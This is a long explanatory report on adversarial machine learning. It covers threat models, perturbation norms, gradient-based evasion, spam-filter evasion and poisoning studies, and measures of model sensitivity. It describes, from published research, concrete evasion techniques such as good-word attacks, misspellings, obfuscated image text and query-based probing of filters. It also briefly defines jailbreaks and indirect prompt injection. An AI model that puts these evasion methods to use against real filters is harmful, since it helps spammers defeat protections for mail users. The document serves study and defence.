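# Threat models in adversarial machine learning: real attackers, sensitivity analysis and the feasibility of attacks

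## Adversarial examples, threat models and two reasons to study attacks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of inputs and training data chosen to make a machine learning model fail, and of ways to build models that withstand them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines its subject as attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems. The field covers both a spammer who rewrites an advertisement until it gets past a mail filter and a researcher who alters a photograph by amounts too small to see until an image recogniser labels it an ostrich. The mathematics of the two cases overlaps a great deal, but only the spammer has something to gain. Much of the disagreement in the field is over how far results about imagined attackers apply to real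 ones.

### Classifiers and their errors

Most models in this literature are classifiers, which assign an input, such as an email or an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. They usually do this by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues describe SpamBayes, a popular email filter that learns from messages people have labelled as spam or legitimate. It scores each word by how many messages of each kind contain it. If the training data has equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, and "pharmacy" appears in 190 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones, the word's raw score is 190/200, or 0.95. SpamBayes adjusts the scores of rare words, combines the scores of a new message's most telling words into one number between 0 and 1, and compares that number with two thresholds. By default,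 it labels a message legitimate at 0.15 or below, spam above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

Spam that the filter labels legitimate is a false negative, and legitimate mail that it labels spam is a false positive. Lowering the upper threshold catches more spam but also causes more false positives. Developers estimate how often a classifier errs by holding back some labelled examples from training and then counting its mistakes on them. If the filter mislabels 20 of 1,000 held-back messages, its test error is 2%.

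Test error estimates how often a spam filter will misclassify mail that resembles its test data. A spammer who studies the filter deliberately writes mail that differs from that data. This is why Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, objected to the usual assumption that data arise independently of the classifier.

The model is also only one part of what an attacker faces. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, use "ML system" to mean the model and everything around it, including the preprocessing of inputs and the handling of the model's output. In some intrusion detectors, for example, an input that matches a known signature never reaches a model.

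### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means altering a harmful input to get it past a trained model at the time of use, without changing the model itself. Spammers were doing this before researchers had a theory of it. Dalvi and colleagues describe how spammers inserted innocent words into their messages and broke up suspicious ones with stray punctuation.

Poisoning changes the model by altering its training data. An attacker might send emails full of ordinary words to a company that retrains its spam filter on incoming mail. After training on these emails as spam, the filter gives the ordinary words higher spam scores and starts to filter out legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues found that such messages made SpamBayes practically useless once they formed 1% of the training set.

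An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model err. Vassilev and colleagues, like many writers on images, add that the input should be similar to some original. The broader definition is better for comparing fields, since a spam message written from scratch has no original.

### Threat models

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Calling a model "robust" means little without one, because the claim doesn't specify what the model is robust against. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a threat model is needed even when security is not the motive. Without one, either no experiment can refute a claimed defence or a trivial attack can, such as replacing the whole image. Apruzzese and colleagues also include the attacker's strategy, which is how the attacker uses their knowledge and abilities.

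Consider a seller of fake pills whose advertisements must pass a company's copy of SpamBayes.

The seller wants possible buyers to see a readable advertisement. The seller benefits only from false negatives, not from legitimate mail being labelled spam. A score below 0.15 is ideal, but some mail programs leave "unsure" messages in the inbox, so with those programs any score up to 0.9 is enough. It also doesn't matter to the seller which advertisement gets through.

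As for knowledge, the seller can download SpamBayes and learn exactly how it computes scores. But the scores depend on the company's own mail, which the seller has never read. The seller can partly guess what that mail contains, since most offices use words like "meeting" and few discuss discount pills. If the seller had an account behind the same filter, they could also send it trial messages and see how the filter classifies them.

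The seller can write any text and send it many times, but cannot edit the filter. Dalvi and colleagues note that a spammer will also not alter an email so much that it stops helping to sell the product. The messages the seller is both able and willing to send make up the seller's action space. If the company retrains the filter on incoming mail, the seller also has some influence over the training data, which makes poisoning possible.

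This threat model does not limit how much a message may differ from an earlier one. Researchers who work on images usually do set such a limit, and they express it with a norm.

### Norms and the budget ε

A norm is a rule for turning a list of changes into a single size. Take an image of three grey pixels with brightness values 100, 150 and 200, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and three altered versions of it:

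| Altered image | Largest change to any pixel (ℓ∞) | Total length of the change (ℓ2) | Number of pixels changed (ℓ0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103, 150, 196 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 104, 154, 204 | 4 | about 6.9 | 3 |
| 100, 150, 0 | 200 | 200 | 1 |

The length in the third column comes from Pythagoras: the first altered image has changes of 3, 0 and −4, and the square root of 9 + 0 + 16 is 5. (Strictly, the count of changed pixels is not a norm, but the literature treats it as one.)

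The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size a study allows. Under the largest-change norm, ε = 4 allows the first two altered images but not the third. Under the length norm, ε = 5 allows only the first. A budget of one changed pixel allows only the third, in which a light pixel has turned black. Interpreting a value of ε therefore requires knowing the norm and the scale of the inputs.

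Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the largest-change norm by the limited precision of digital images. Many images store only 256 levels of brightness, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to a difference smaller than one level. They also allowed much larger changes, setting ε = 0.25 for handwritten digits with brightness from 0 to 1. People can still read the digits after changes of this size, but a network with a test error of about 1% misread 89.4% of the altered digits.

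In many image studies, the attacker receives a random test input and may change it only within a small norm limit. This report calls that setting the standard rules. Carlini and colleagues describe a common measure of worst-case robustness under these rules, which is the model's average loss (a number for how wrong its output is) when every test input is given the permitted change that raises its loss the most. Finding the worst change exactly is usually intractable, so researchers run the best attack they have, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

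### Gradients, queries and boxes

A real photograph has too many permitted changes to try them all. Even the three-pixel image has 729 permitted versions when each pixel may change by up to 4 levels in either direction. A faster method uses the gradient, a list with one number per pixel that gives how fast the score rises as that pixel gets brighter.

Suppose the three numbers are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, and the attacker wants a higher score with ε = 4 under the largest-change norm. The best move is to brighten the first and third pixels and darken the second, each by 4. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, it rises by 4 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 3.2. This is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, who usually apply it to the loss instead of a class score. For a weighted sum, the rise equals ε times the average size of the weights times the number of pixels, so tiny changes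 to an image with 100,000 pixels can add up to a large change in the score.

Computing a gradient directly requires access to the model's internals. A white-box attacker has this access and knows everything else about the model. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs, called queries, and see the outputs. The output may be a full score or only the final label, which gives the attacker less information. In a transfer attack, the attacker avoids most of the querying by building a substitute model, preparing the attack on it, and then using the attack on the real model.

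These labels are imprecise. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, point out that even an attacker with "zero knowledge" knows what task the classifier performs, and so has a fair idea of what kind of data it was trained on. The pill seller, who knows the algorithm but not the word scores, is somewhere in between.

### Someone to stop, or a way to measure

The attacker in a threat model may be someone to stop or a means of finding a model's worst behaviour. A researcher with the first purpose has to describe a real person or group correctly, including their goals, what they can access and what they would bother to do. For the second purpose, the "attacker" is a search procedure and doesn't need to resemble anyone real. Its limits make the measurement well defined, and the result is a sensitivity analysis, a measure of how much a model's output can change when its input changes. Carlini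 and colleagues give both reasons for studying defences, the second because a deliberate search can expose rare failures that random testing would miss. They add a third reason, tracking how far models fall short of human abilities, which also uses the attacker as a measuring tool. They think the researcher's motive should shape the evaluation.

Suppose a researcher lets a program change every pixel in a photograph of a stop sign by at most ε, and the program finds a version that the classifier labels as a speed limit sign, though people see no difference. This result clearly demonstrates the classifier's sensitivity to small changes, even if nobody would ever attack a real sign. But it is weak evidence about road safety because a vandal can simply knock the sign over, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observed in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Retraining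 the classifier to resist every change within ε would correct the measured fault but wouldn't prevent that kind of attack.

The experiment still has some value for security. Carlini and colleagues think it almost certain that a model which fails against small norm-bounded changes will also fail under more realistic threat models. They do not claim that a model which withstands those changes will also withstand realistic attacks, so a good score under the standard rules is much weaker evidence about security than a bad one.

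The purpose also affects which attack to run. To measure sensitivity, Biggio and Roli recommend looking for the smallest change that causes an error. To assess security, they recommend using the attacker's whole budget to make the model as confidently wrong as possible. An attacker who wants to succeed has no reason to stop at the first change that barely works. They also recommend repeating the security test at larger and larger budgets.

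### A short chronology

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied attacks that evade spam filters, followed soon afterwards by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek. Vassilev and colleagues trace work on evasion back to 1988. From 2006, researchers also studied poisoning attacks on malware signatures, spam filters and detectors of unusual network traffic.

In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to find inputs that fooled neural networks. Biggio and colleagues wanted to know how an attacker might evade spam and malware detectors. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues were trying to understand what networks learn, and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group had expected that changing a network's answer would take visible changes to the object or its background, but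 almost imperceptible changes were enough. In their experiments, slight, well-chosen distortions reduced the accuracy of a digit classifier with a test error of 1.64% to zero, whereas random noise strong enough to make digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified.

The fast gradient sign method made such examples quick to produce, and many papers on small perturbations followed, most of them about images. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers in the two years before their survey. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that 63% concerned computer vision. Nicholas Carlini's public list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda University's automated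 continuation of the list (2026) had added 2,806 by 1 September 2026, but a classifier picks the papers, so some will be off topic.

Attention has since turned to language models. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get round a model's safety training. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will process on someone else's behalf. Vassilev and colleagues give a separate taxonomy for attacks on generative models. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of the field, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) note that work on these attacks typically considers tool use, how an interaction unfolds and constraints on content, rather than small norm budgets.

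## Spam filtering: research that began with real attackers

Anyone who studied spam evasion could compare a theory with the mail in their own inbox. They could see which tricks spammers used and how the tricks changed as filters improved.

### How word scores add up

SpamBayes is one of many filters that judge a message by its words. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes another, which the programmer Paul Graham trained on about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages. For each word, the filter estimates the probability that a message containing it is spam. It then combines the fifteen probabilities furthest from 0.5 using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

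In Graham's mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. As odds, these are about 32 to 1 and 99 to 1. Multiplying them gives about 3,200 to 1, or a 99.97% probability that a message containing both words is spam. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the words score 3.5 and 4.6, for a total of 8.1. A word with a probability of 0.01 scores −4.6 and cancels "sexy" exactly. Researchers call this a naive Bayes filter because it treats each word as separate evidence, even though words tend to occur together.

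Since only the total counts, a spammer can either add words with low scores or remove words with high ones. One spam message got past Graham's filter because it happened to mention Perl, Python and Tcl, programming languages that often came up in his legitimate mail. Most people's filters would have treated those words as neutral. Graham therefore wanted each user to have their own trained filter, so that a spammer couldn't tune one message to get past them all.

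### Misspellings, innocent words and pictures

Many spammers tried to hide the incriminating words. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* quotes spam containing "v.ia.g.ra" and spam that splits up "click here" with HTML comments, which mail programs don't display.

These tricks defeat a filter that looks for exact words. Against a filter that learns, a misspelling helps only until the filter has learned it, and can then be stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported a spam probability of 0.9848 for "Viagra" and 0.9998 for "V1agra", or odds of about 65 to 1 and 5,000 to 1, because legitimate correspondents don't write "V1agra". Graham admitted that the gap would be smaller for most people, since much of his own mail was about spam and mentioned Viagra innocently.

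However, spammers can misspell a word in so many ways that a filter may see each variant too rarely to learn a score for it. In *Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching in Explicit Feature Space*, Sculley, Wachman and Brodley listed the 25 most common variants of "Viagra" in a public collection of spam from 2005, including "Viaggra", "V|agra" and "visagra", and noted that there were hundreds more.

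They solved this by scoring short overlapping strings of characters instead of words. "Viagra" contains the four-character strings "Viag", "iagr" and "agra", and "V1agra" shares only the last of these. But the filter also records each string without its second character, which turns both "Viag" and "V1ag" into "Vag", so the disguised word shares more strings with the original.

Sculley and colleagues entered four versions of this filter in a 2006 competition, which measured the chance that a random spam message gets a lower spam score than a random legitimate one. On public English mail, that chance was 0.04% to 0.06% for their versions and 0.3% for the median entry. On one private collection, their versions scored 0.32% to 0.39%, slightly worse than the median. These figures cover all the spam in each collection, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from catching misspellings.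 In tests for a later entry, *Relaxed Online SVMs*, strings of exactly four characters consistently gave the best results.

Spammers also padded their messages with random dictionary words or passages from books and news stories. Graham found that this did little, because most of the added words had never appeared in his mail and so counted as roughly neutral. He thought that only rewriting the sales pitch in blander language was likely to succeed. People had to do that by hand for every message, because spamming software couldn't: "It would take AI to do that." Language models can now do this rewriting with little human work, but it is still true, as Graham also argued, that a bland pitch attracts fewer buyers.

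Spammers also hid words by putting them in images. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, found attached images in 4% of about 21,000 spam messages they received between October 2004 and August 2005. Between April and August 2006, the share was 25%. The body of such a message often contained meaningless text to mislead word-based filters. Fumera and colleagues proposed extracting the text from the image with optical character recognition (OCR) and scoring it like any other text. They wrote that spammers weren't yet distorting the text in their images but would probably start.

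Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, copied three kinds of distortion that spammers used to obscure text in images: speckled colours, misaligned letters over random shapes, and thin lines through the letters. They tested these on SpamAssassin, a filter that adds up points from many separate rules and labels a message spam when the total passes 5. Its OCR rule adds 3 points if it finds a word such as "stock" in an image.

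They took 1,779 real spam messages, replaced the images with their own, and increased the distortion to the limit of what people could read. At that limit, the speckled colours and the thin lines reduced the OCR rule's detection rate from 100% to zero, while the misaligned letters reduced it to about 66%. The whole SpamAssassin filter, with its word classifier and Internet checks switched on, still caught between 75% and 90% of the messages that got past the OCR rule. On the spammers' original images, it caught over 80% without the OCR rule and only 6% more with it. Testing the OCR rule alone would therefore have greatly overstated how much the distortions helped spammers.

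### Evasion at the lowest cost

Dalvi and colleagues modeled this contest as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through and loses some amount for each change made to it. The loss represents anything that makes the altered message less useful, such as a weaker sales pitch.

Suppose a message scores 3.5 and must score below 0 to get through. Each innocent word the spammer adds lowers the score by 1 and costs 1. The spammer can also misspell one word, which lowers the score by 2.5 and costs 3. Adding four innocent words brings the score to −0.5 at a cost of 4. Misspelling the word and adding one innocent word also costs 4 but only brings the score to 0, so the spammer would need a second innocent word, for a total cost of 5. The minimum cost of evasion is therefore 4, so the spammer gains 6 by sending a message worth 10 but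 wouldn't send one worth 3.

A real message can be changed in thousands of ways, and finding the combination that evades the filter with the least effort is a form of the knapsack problem, which has no known fast exact solution. Dalvi and colleagues approximate the solution by rounding the scores. Their program then goes through the changes one feature at a time, recording the easiest way to achieve each total reduction in the spam score.

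Next, the filter adapts. Write A(x) for the message that the spammer would send in place of spam message x. For an incoming message x′, the filter calculates

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x for which A(x) = x′.

The filter finds every original that the spammer would have turned into this message and adds up their probabilities. It then weighs the total against the probability of seeing x′ in legitimate mail, given the costs of both kinds of error. The search is manageable because the lowest-cost disguise contains only necessary changes, so undoing any one of them would get the message blocked again.

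For one experiment, they used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer gained 20 points for a successful spam message and lost 1 for each word added or replaced, and could make up to 20 changes. In another version, the spammer lost points according to the length of the added text and could add up to 200 characters. The results below are for a filter that loses 10 points for blocking a legitimate message and 1 for missing a spam message.

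| What the spammer does | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the adapted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 of 481 | – |
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter performed far worse when words were added to spam, while the adapted filter did about as well against this attack as the ordinary one did with no attack. In the tests with added text, the adapted filter blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer is unlikely to send spam unaltered, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably legitimate.

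The adapted filter also relies heavily on its model of the spammer. If a spammer could easily have disguised a message but didn't, the formula above gives that message zero probability of being spam, and the filter lets it through. The experiment couldn't reveal this weakness, because the simulated spammer always behaved exactly as the model assumed.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides take turns repeatedly, and the game never reached a stable state. The innocent words the spammer used most became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. In the next round they looked innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

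Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, pointed out that this spammer plans against the original filter and never against the adapted one. They looked instead for an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy. Suppose a detector for computers hijacked by spammers flags any machine that sends more than a certain number of emails a day. The spammers cut their volume to just under the limit. The defender would like to lower the limit, but lowering it too far flags too many innocent machines. If the detector still misses too much at equilibrium, adjusting the limit won't help and the defender needs a different kind of evidence.

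### Finding out what gets through

The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game knows the score of every word. A real one has to guess or experiment.

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks that John Graham-Cumming tried in 2004 against POPFile, a naive Bayes filter. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the copies were delivered. In the second, he included a remote image that reported back whenever a message got through, and trained another filter on the words in the successful messages. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter. Blocking remote images stops this second attack.

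A spammer could also research the target. In a mailing-list discussion that year, a participant suggested collecting words from web pages where the target's email address appears. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that he had tried this on himself. About 40% of the uncommon words near his address were "pure ham", meaning they strongly indicated legitimate mail. He found the method practical but less effective than the attack with feedback.

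Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries an attacker needs in general. They called perfect knowledge an unrealistic assumption and replaced it with a weaker one. Their attacker starts with one message the filter blocks and one it accepts, and can send any message to a test account to see whether it arrives. The attacker also has an ideal spam message, the one that sells best, and a penalty for each departure from it. The attacker must find a message that gets through with close to the lowest possible penalty, using a number of queries that stays manageable as the number of features grows. This is easier than reconstructing the whole filter.

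For filters that add up word scores, they proved that an attacker can always get spam through with at most twice the minimum number of word changes, if every added or removed word counts equally. The algorithm starts from a message the filter accepts and lists its differences from the spam the attacker wants to send. It undoes each difference in turn and keeps the reversal if the message still gets through. Then it tries to replace any two remaining differences with a single new one. It stops when neither step works. If a solution with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most helpful change could replace the two least helpful ones in the current message, so the algorithm wouldn't have stopped.

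The attacker succeeds without learning all the word scores. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change how the filter classifies a message is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

They tested the algorithm on two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled. Both filters add up word scores, but maximum entropy training sets the scores to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the attacker needed a median of 23 word changes and 261,000 queries against naive Bayes, and 10 changes and 119,000 queries against maximum entropy. Restricting the attacker to the 1,000 most common English words in the training mail cut the queries to 25,000 and 10,000, but required a few more changes. The attacks never used more than 50% more word changes than the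 minimum possible.

These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker couldn't start the attack, which were 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy. A quarter of a million queries is also a lot of email to send just to disguise one advertisement. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and said that a spammer who knew the field could succeed with far fewer queries.

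### Lists of good words

A list of innocent words that works for many messages would be more useful to a spammer. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many such words it takes to get half of the currently blocked spam past the same two filters.

Adding random dictionary words hurt the spammer, because so much spam already contained them that an average dictionary word counted as evidence of spam. Common English words helped a little, but the spammer needed between about 850 and 2,100 of them. Without querying the filter, the spammer did best by choosing words that are frequent in ordinary English text, such as news articles, and rare in spam. With the right source of text, 112 words were enough for naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy.

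Querying the filter improved the lists of good words considerably. The attacker first changes an accepted message towards a blocked one, one word at a time, until the filter blocks it. This gives a message that the filter only just blocks. If adding a word gets this message accepted, the word is good. A longer procedure then compares the good words to find the strongest.

| How the attacker finds words | Naive Bayes: words needed (queries) | Maximum entropy: words needed (queries) |
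|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Takes the first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Searches for the strongest words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was far easier to beat with queries. It gave extreme scores to more words than naive Bayes, and an attacker who found the words it scored as most innocent needed only nine of them to beat it. Someone choosing between the filters by test error would therefore have picked the one more vulnerable to this attack.

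The queries are more worthwhile when the filter protects more people. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, whereas even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

The only defence they found effective was frequent retraining. For the earlier message that scored 3.5, retraining might mean that each innocent word lowers the score by only 0.25, while the misspelling still lowers it by 2.5. Using innocent words alone would then cost the spammer 15. The misspelling would lower the score to 1, and five innocent words would lower it to −0.25, for a total cost of 8. The spammer would still send a message worth 10 but would keep only 2 instead of 6. A message worth 7, which used to be profitable, would no longer be worth disguising.

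In the experiment, lists of the strongest words cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 87% and the amount that maximum entropy blocked by 99.9%. After retraining on mail that included disguised spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. However, the simulated spammer didn't look for new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

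### A payload, a market and changing mail

Spam researchers could put limits on the attacker without choosing an arbitrary perturbation budget, because a spam message has to sell something. Graham called the message the spammers' Achilles heel, because they can disguise everything else but must still deliver it. Fumera and colleagues made a similar point about phishing, where an email supposedly from a bank looks suspicious if its text is heavily distorted.

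Spammers also have to make a profit. Graham put the response rate to spam at no more than 15 per million recipients, compared with 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue. Spam was profitable only because sending it cost almost nothing. A filter can therefore drive a spammer out of business without catching every message, if it lowers the response rate enough by blocking messages or forcing the spammer to weaken them.

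Fawcett argued that researchers lost much of this realism by treating spam filtering as ordinary text classification on a fixed dataset. He wanted them to study the problem "in vivo", meaning as it occurs in a working email account, where mail arrives over time and a person reads it.

Fixed datasets hide the fact that the two kinds of filtering error do very different amounts of harm and that the mix of mail keeps changing. In one user's mailbox, the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. Suppose that a missed spam message counts for 1 penalty point and a blocked legitimate message for 10. Filter A misses 10% of spam and blocks 0.5% of legitimate mail, while filter B misses 2% of spam and blocks 2% of legitimate mail. On 1,000 messages of which 90% are spam, A gets 95 points and B gets 38. When only 32% are spam, A gets 66 and B about 142. Neither filter is better in general,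 and a test on a single fixed mixture would wrongly suggest that one is.

The content of spam changes as well. Fawcett tracked word frequencies through one archive for 2002 and found that "nigeria" and "assistance" surged in the same week, during a wave of bank-transfer scams. Other words, such as "free" and "click", came and went all year. Some of this drift happens because spammers have new things to sell. The rest happens because they react to filters, and a dataset collected before a filter goes into use can't contain their reactions to it.

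### How realistic the early papers were

Early spam papers often fell short of this standard themselves. Dalvi and colleagues assumed a spammer with complete knowledge of the filter, and they invented the spammer's gain of 20 per message and cost of 1 per word. Their legitimate mail came from a linguistics list, which hardly resembles most people's inboxes. Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption of complete knowledge but set their filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, which they admitted "may sound excessive". They attributed part of this rate to users' labelling mistakes and said filters set to 5% were even more vulnerable.

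Some published attacks worked but made no commercial sense. In 2006 Graham-Cumming tested a way to dilute a filter's word scores by flooding it with spam messages that each contained one meaningless eight-letter word. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 real spam messages delivered, and he called the attack impractical.

The poisoning attack of Nelson and colleagues on SpamBayes is a harder case because it took little effort and worked in the laboratory. When the paper appeared, Justin Mason, who had co-authored a 2004 report on a very similar attack, told SpamBayes developers about it. In the earlier attack, common words added to spam caused a filter to block more legitimate mail. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) said he hadn't seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since the 2004 report. One likely reason is that spammers earn nothing when a filter blocks legitimate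 mail. Mason still thought the proposed defence might be worth adding.

Having real attackers didn't guarantee that researchers would study real attacks, but it did let them find out what attackers did, because spam arrives in bulk and people can keep it. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, ran SpamAssassin's tests on 169,274 spam messages collected over five years to see which construction techniques died out and which persisted alongside the filters. Wang, Irani and Pu, in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, studied 5.1 million messages from 1998 to 2013.

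Observing real attackers can also show why an effective attack stays rare. A contributor to *spam classification breaker*, the 2004 discussion in which Graham-Cumming took part, described a simple way to beat a personal filter. The spammer replies to the target's post on a public mailing list, keeping the subject line and quoting the whole post, which almost certainly contains words that the target's filter trusts. The contributor had seen real spammers do this, but very rarely. It costs much more than sending one message to millions of addresses, and a sales pitch attached to the recipient's own post doesn't sell well.

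## Attacks as a test of how sensitive a model is

Research on small changes to images began with Szegedy and colleagues' study of what neural networks learn, not with a real attacker like the spammer. For each network and image they tried, they found a barely visible change that caused an error.

Different networks shared some of these errors. Images altered to fool one digit classifier also fooled a second, smaller one 20.3% of the time, while random noise about one and a half times as large never did. Some altered images even fooled networks trained on entirely different examples.

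Goodfellow (2018) explained in a talk that few researchers had cared about such errors earlier because, until about 2013, classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary data that one more kind was unremarkable.

### A problem that is easy to score

To count a classifier's errors on new images, a researcher needs the correct labels, which a person usually has to supply. Making small changes to images that already have labels avoids this step, because a change too slight to alter what a picture shows leaves its label correct. Goodfellow and colleagues described this as replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. Fixing ε, the maximum size of the change, also lets different laboratories compare results.

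Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) give a similar justification in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The input a model handles worst could be any possible image, and nobody has labels for all of them. But a program can search for bad cases close to a labelled image without needing more labels.

The result is a toy problem, one that researchers have simplified so they can study it precisely. Catherine Olsson, a machine learning researcher, distinguished unsolved research problems like this from real-world threats, and observed that journalists and policymakers often confuse the two. Nicholas Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* gives a good example, a picture of a cat that a classifier labels "guacamole" after a slight change. Carlini said that nobody is going to attack anything this way, but that the error points to something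 fundamental about machine learning models. Gilmer and colleagues object when papers present such work as security, but they explicitly exempt studies with other aims.

### Why small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues thought adversarial examples lay in rare pockets among ordinary images, where random sampling would almost never find them. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simpler explanation that applies even to a model that only computes a weighted sum of its inputs.

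If a model has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and each input can change by 0.01, then changing one input moves the score by 0.001. The fast gradient sign method gives each change the same sign as that input's weight, so the effects add up and the score rises by 1.0.

If the directions are random instead, most of the effects cancel. The average movement is zero, and its variance is the sum of the squares of the individual effects, 1,000 × 0.001². The typical movement is the square root of that, about 0.03. In general, with n inputs and weights of size m, the worst change moves the score by εmn and a random one typically moves it by εm√n. The worst change therefore moves the score √n times as far, which is about 32 times for this model and 388 times for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values.

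Suppose an input scores 0.2 above the threshold. An attacker can push the score below the threshold by changing each of the input's values by slightly more than 0.002. Random changes five times as large would do so less than once in a billion tries, because 0.2 is more than six times their typical effect on the score. The model is therefore both nearly immune to random noise and very easy to attack.

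*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) describes proofs of the same pattern for some other families of classifiers. It reports that if resistance to random noise stays fixed, there is a change of size proportional to 1/√n that causes an error.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave much like weighted sums over short distances, because designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. When they moved a digit steadily in the direction of the attack, the network kept misreading it over a wide range, which doesn't fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. A network trained with random changes to every pixel still misread 86.2% of adversarial digits, only slightly less than the 89.4% for ordinary training. Training on adversarial digits, or adversarial training, reduced the figure to 17.9%.

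The linear account also explains why different networks make the same mistakes, since they learn roughly the same weights from similar data. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a deliberately non-linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linearity was a major cause of the shared errors but not the only one.

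### Three measures

There are several ways to turn this sensitivity into a number. Write f(x) for the model's answer to input x, y for the correct label, L for the loss and D for the size of a change. Carlini and colleagues give two common definitions:

worst-case loss = average over (x, y) of the largest L(f(x′), y) with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

smallest error-causing change = average over (x, y) of the smallest D(x, x′) with f(x′) ≠ y

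A third measure uses no attacker. For random noise η of a fixed size,

error rate under noise = average over (x, y) of the probability that f(x + η) ≠ y

Suppose the 1,000-input model correctly classifies three examples, with scores 0.05, 0.2 and 1.5 above the threshold. The loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and changes of 0.01 to each input are allowed.

| Measure | Question it answers | Result |
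|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss | For what share of inputs does some permitted change cause an error? | 2 of 3 |
| Smallest error-causing change | How far is an input, on average, from an error? | about 0.006 |
| Error rate under noise | How often does a random change cause an error? | about 2% |

The worst permitted change lowers each score by 1.0, which is enough to cause an error on the first two inputs. The distances to an error are 0.0005, 0.002 and 0.015, so the third input accounts for most of the average distance. Almost all the errors under noise come from the first input, which the model gets wrong about 6% of the time.

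Each number can be misleading on its own. The worst-case loss depends heavily on ε, since only one of the three inputs fails at 0.001 and all three fail at 0.02. The average distance can hide a few very fragile inputs. A model can also resist changes because it barely responds to anything. One linear digit classifier that Szegedy and colleagues tested needed an average change of 0.14 before it made an error, compared with 0.058 for a neural network, but its ordinary test error was 20%, compared with 1.64% for the network.

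The measures can differ widely in practice. On the same network, random noise of 0.1, more than one and a half times the size of the well-chosen changes, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of inputs.

Even the worst-case loss is only partly a worst case, because it takes the worst change to each input but then averages over inputs that nobody chose for being easy to attack (Goodfellow, 2019, *A Research Agenda*). A model could score well and still have a group of inputs on which it fails after a tiny change.

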